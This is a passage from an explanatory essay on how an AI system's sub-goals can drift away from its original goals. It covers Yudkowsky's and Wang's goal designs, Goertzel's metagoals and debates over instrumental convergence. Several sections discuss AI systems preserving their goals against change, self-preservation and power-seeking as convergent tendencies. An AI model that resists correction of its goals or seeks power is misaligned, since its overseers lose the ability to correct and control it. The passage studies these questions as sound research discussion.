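The second row illustrates Wang's point that an old sub-goal may be useful again, but a robot of Yudkowsky's kind could get the same benefit. Suppose it takes one minute to pick up the key now and five minutes to come back for it later. Picking it up now saves time on average if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the owner will change her mind. The robot could then keep the sub-goal because it serves the goal of saving her time. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of someone who always leaves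 for the airport half an hour early. On most days the extra time is wasted, but the habit still serves the traveller's goals because missing a flight would be so much worse.

Yudkowsky's design is less predictable if the cancelled goal was the system's only one. He suggests that the system might then stop, act at random, or lock on to old sub-goals that it had failed to cancel. The last outcome would be alienation, which the design is meant to prevent, but he expects it only if the parts that cancel old sub-goals have broken down.

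### Education or initial goals

Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) debated what this means for AI safety in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*. Luke Muehlhauser then headed the Singularity Institute, which had published Yudkowsky's design. Wang argued that designers can't make an AI safe by choosing its initial goals carefully, because the goals it acts on will also depend on beliefs it forms from experience. He compared this to having children, since nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He thought an AI's education, particularly early on, would affect its behavior more than its initial goals would. But he didn't think education could guarantee safety either, because even a well-meaning system can do harm through ignorance.

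One reader commented that people are terrible at educating children, so if Wang was right, trying to build such a system sounded deeply irresponsible. This shows that Wang's view is not reassuring, though he could still be right about how goals develop.

Muehlhauser accepted that an AI's sub-goals would change with experience, but he expected an advanced AI to protect its final goals. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future.

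This only partly answers Wang, because a system could keep its original goals unchanged and still spend nearly all its time on goals it derived long ago. Bostrom's argument does give the system a reason to prevent that too, since alienated sub-goals use time and resources that its original goals need. But the system can act on this reason only if it checks its original goals often enough to notice the problem.

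Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent has to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it doesn't, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. A natural reply is that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to abandon it, and can foresee that abandoning it will make the goal harder to achieve.

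Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* offers some support for the idea that agents preserve their goals. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. She can keep her desires and then choose either prize *a* or prize *b*, or she can adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three. But this depends on the choice she faces. If all she wants is to press a certain button, and pressing it changes her desires, then pressing it is still the best way to satisfy the desires she has now.

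These arguments are about agents that decide whether to change their goals. A system whose sub-goals gradually stop serving its original goal never makes that decision, so its goals could change even if it would have refused to change them when asked.

### Goertzel on limiting change

Goertzel expects an AI's goals to change as it develops, but he thinks designers can influence how much. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he responded to Bostrom's claim that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Goertzel replied that in practice intelligence and goals are "highly and subtly interdependent". He thought that a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would very likely end up with some less idiotic goal. A commenter objected that some people happily spend their lives on pi. Goertzel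 acknowledged that both his and Muehlhauser's views about how AI would turn out rested more on intuition than on argument.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes a way to limit change without forbidding it. He doubts that engineers can simply lock an AI's goals in place, because its adaptable parts would often find ways around the locked ones. He would instead give it a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals should change. In the simplest version, the system tries to make each change in its goals smaller than the last:

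*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* · *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)).

*G*(*t*) is the system's top-level goals at time *t*, *d* measures how different two sets of goals are, *N* is the length of a period, and *c* is a fixed number below 1. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the goals change by 8 units in the first period. They must then change by less than 4 units in the second period, less than 2 in the third, and so on, so the total further change is less than 8 units however long the system runs. If *c* is 0.9, the total further change is less than 72 units.

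Goertzel doesn't expect the changes to shrink to nothing, because new events will keep disturbing the system. For example, if each change were half the size of the last plus 1 unit from new events, the changes would settle at 2 units per period. Even small changes like these could add up to a large shift in the goals if they kept going in the same direction. A second kind of metagoal is meant to let the goals keep changing and only limits how fast they change.

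Goertzel bases the first proposal on the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, if a rule brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeating it moves every starting point toward the same final point, which the rule leaves unchanged. One such rule is to halve a number and add 3. Starting from 0 gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and starting from 20 gives 13, 9.5 and 7.75, with both sequences approaching 6. He argues that an AI with the metagoal would behave like this on average, so that the probabilities of its states, including its goals, would settle into a stable pattern.

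He only sketches the proof, and one step looks doubtful. The metagoal compares a system with its own past, so a system that followed it perfectly would eventually have stable goals. But the theorem also requires two systems with different goals to become more alike. If they did, every such system would end up with the same stable pattern of goals, whatever its designers had originally chosen.

The metagoal could also miss alienation, because the top-level goals might stay the same while old sub-goals determined more and more of what the system did. Goertzel says his approach could fail if, among other things, the chosen measure of difference leaves out something important. To detect alienation, the measure would have to include how much each goal influences the system's behaviour.

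### Different goals, similar sub-goals

If sub-goals can take over, it matters which ones a system is likely to have. Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that very different original goals lead to many of the same sub-goals, a claim Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. His list includes staying in existence, preserving one's goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. A robot that fetches coffee and one that calculates pi both need electricity, and neither can do its job if someone destroys it.

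The claim is that such things would be useful for a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel found the first part reasonable but didn't think the second followed, because it seemed to assume that something like natural selection had produced the agents. Muehlhauser replied that intelligent systems will pursue whatever is generally useful because they work out plans for achieving their goals, rather than just following fixed rules for each situation.

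His reply shows that the argument presupposes goal derivation or something with the same function. A power socket would be useful to Herbert, the robot that collected drinks cans, but Herbert had no way to work out that it should look for one. A system like NARS could derive the goal of finding a socket. An agent like AIXI might also head for the socket, but without representing this as a sub-goal. Instrumental convergence therefore follows from choosing means to ends, and it doesn't show that an intelligent system must represent sub-goals.

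*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* quotes Rob Bensinger, who thinks convergence is a feature of plans themselves. He expects that nearly any plan for a superhumanly ambitious technological goal would kill everyone if someone carried it out, whoever or whatever wrote it. Even if he is right about what successful plans contain, whether a system will adopt such a plan depends on how it chooses among plans.

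#### Gallow's objections

Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her own mind would just delay the milk.

To test the claim more generally, he supposes that Sia's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires and asks what she would probably choose. He finds that, besides preserving her desires, she would tend to favour actions that leave less to chance and actions that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others. If each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, there is an 80 per cent chance that she will wait.

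But wanting more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If her desires are random, she may well be more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but is mostly false, and that at best it weakly supports Bostrom's fear of an existential catastrophe.

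#### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim. He defines power as the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. Suppose one room lets a robot turn a light red or green, and another lets it choose red, green or blue. If each colour is equally likely to be its favourite, the robot has a one in three chance of wanting blue and so preferring the second room. Otherwise, it has no preference between the rooms and chooses at random, which gives it a two in three chance overall of choosing the room with more power.

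Gallow thinks such results are uninteresting if power just means the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost, because power is then trivially useful. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent may accept some cost or risk to gain power, and that they cover more specific goals, such as survival and acquiring information.

He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals is likely to choose. His proof uses a pair of options. With three possible outcomes, the first option would let an agent rule out any one outcome and make the other two equally likely. The second would let it give any one outcome a 60 per cent chance and leave the others at 20 per cent each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose the first option, to be certain of avoiding it. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second,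 which gives it a 60 per cent chance of success instead of 50 per cent.

Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, which nearly any goal would make attractive. He doesn't assume that these agents store power as a goal, because he treats instrumental goals as tendencies to choose some situations over others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that the leading defences of convergence, including theorems about power-seeking, don't support a version strong enough to establish a significant existential risk.

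Convergence also suggests that the sub-goals most likely to become alienated are those that serve many goals. If a system wants money for ten purposes and drops one, it will still want money almost as much. Keeping the sub-goal is sensible, because the other purposes will usually still require money. But this makes it hard to tell when the system has started to pursue money for its own sake.

### Is alienation inevitable?

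A computer usually has enough memory to record where its goals came from. If a system has 10,000 sub-goals with three parents each, it has to store 30,000 links, which take up 240 kilobytes at eight bytes each. That is less than most digital photographs. Updating all the sub-goals after a change takes more work. If every goal has ten children and the tree goes down four levels, dropping one original goal affects 11,110 sub-goals. But Yudkowsky's system would only check a sub-goal when it was about to act on it. Even if every goal had three parents, the system would have to follow at most 120 links to get from the bottom of the tree to the top.

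It is easier for a system to trace a sub-goal back to its original goal than to know whether the links between them still hold, since each link depends on a belief that may have changed. A system that runs for long enough will also have to forget some goals to make room for others, so some sub-goals will lose their parent goals. However, the system could let such a sub-goal fade unless a current goal supported it. NARS processes derived goals independently because Wang designed it to, and even he says in *The self-organization of goals* that the system penalises goals that deviate.

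Wang's point about uncertain knowledge is harder to answer. Suppose a system has 100 old sub-goals, 20 of which are still useful, and that it can tell which are useful with 90 per cent accuracy. It will keep 18 useful sub-goals and 8 useless ones, and drop 2 useful ones. A stricter test would remove more of the useless sub-goals, but usually more of the useful ones too. So a system with limited knowledge is likely to have some alienation unless it drops many sub-goals that still help.

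But this is far from showing that a system must allow alienation to be intelligent. Wang contrasts two kinds of system. One derives only goals that it can prove are consistent with its original goals, while the other's derived goals are independent of the original ones. Yudkowsky's design is neither, because it acts on unproved beliefs but drops a sub-goal when it stops believing that the sub-goal will help. The Sokoban network is a narrow working example of something similar, since it usually dropped a bad plan once researchers stopped forcing it to keep one.

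How an agent stores its goals may matter just as much when it keeps a written task list. Suppose the list includes "convert the figures to euros" but not the reason, and the user cancels the section of the report that needed euros. The agent may convert the figures anyway. Researchers could test this by cancelling the parent goal partway through a task and comparing agents whose lists give a reason for each item with agents whose lists don't. They should also put an obstacle in the way of the conversion, to check whether the agent still has the goal of converting the figures or is only working through its list.
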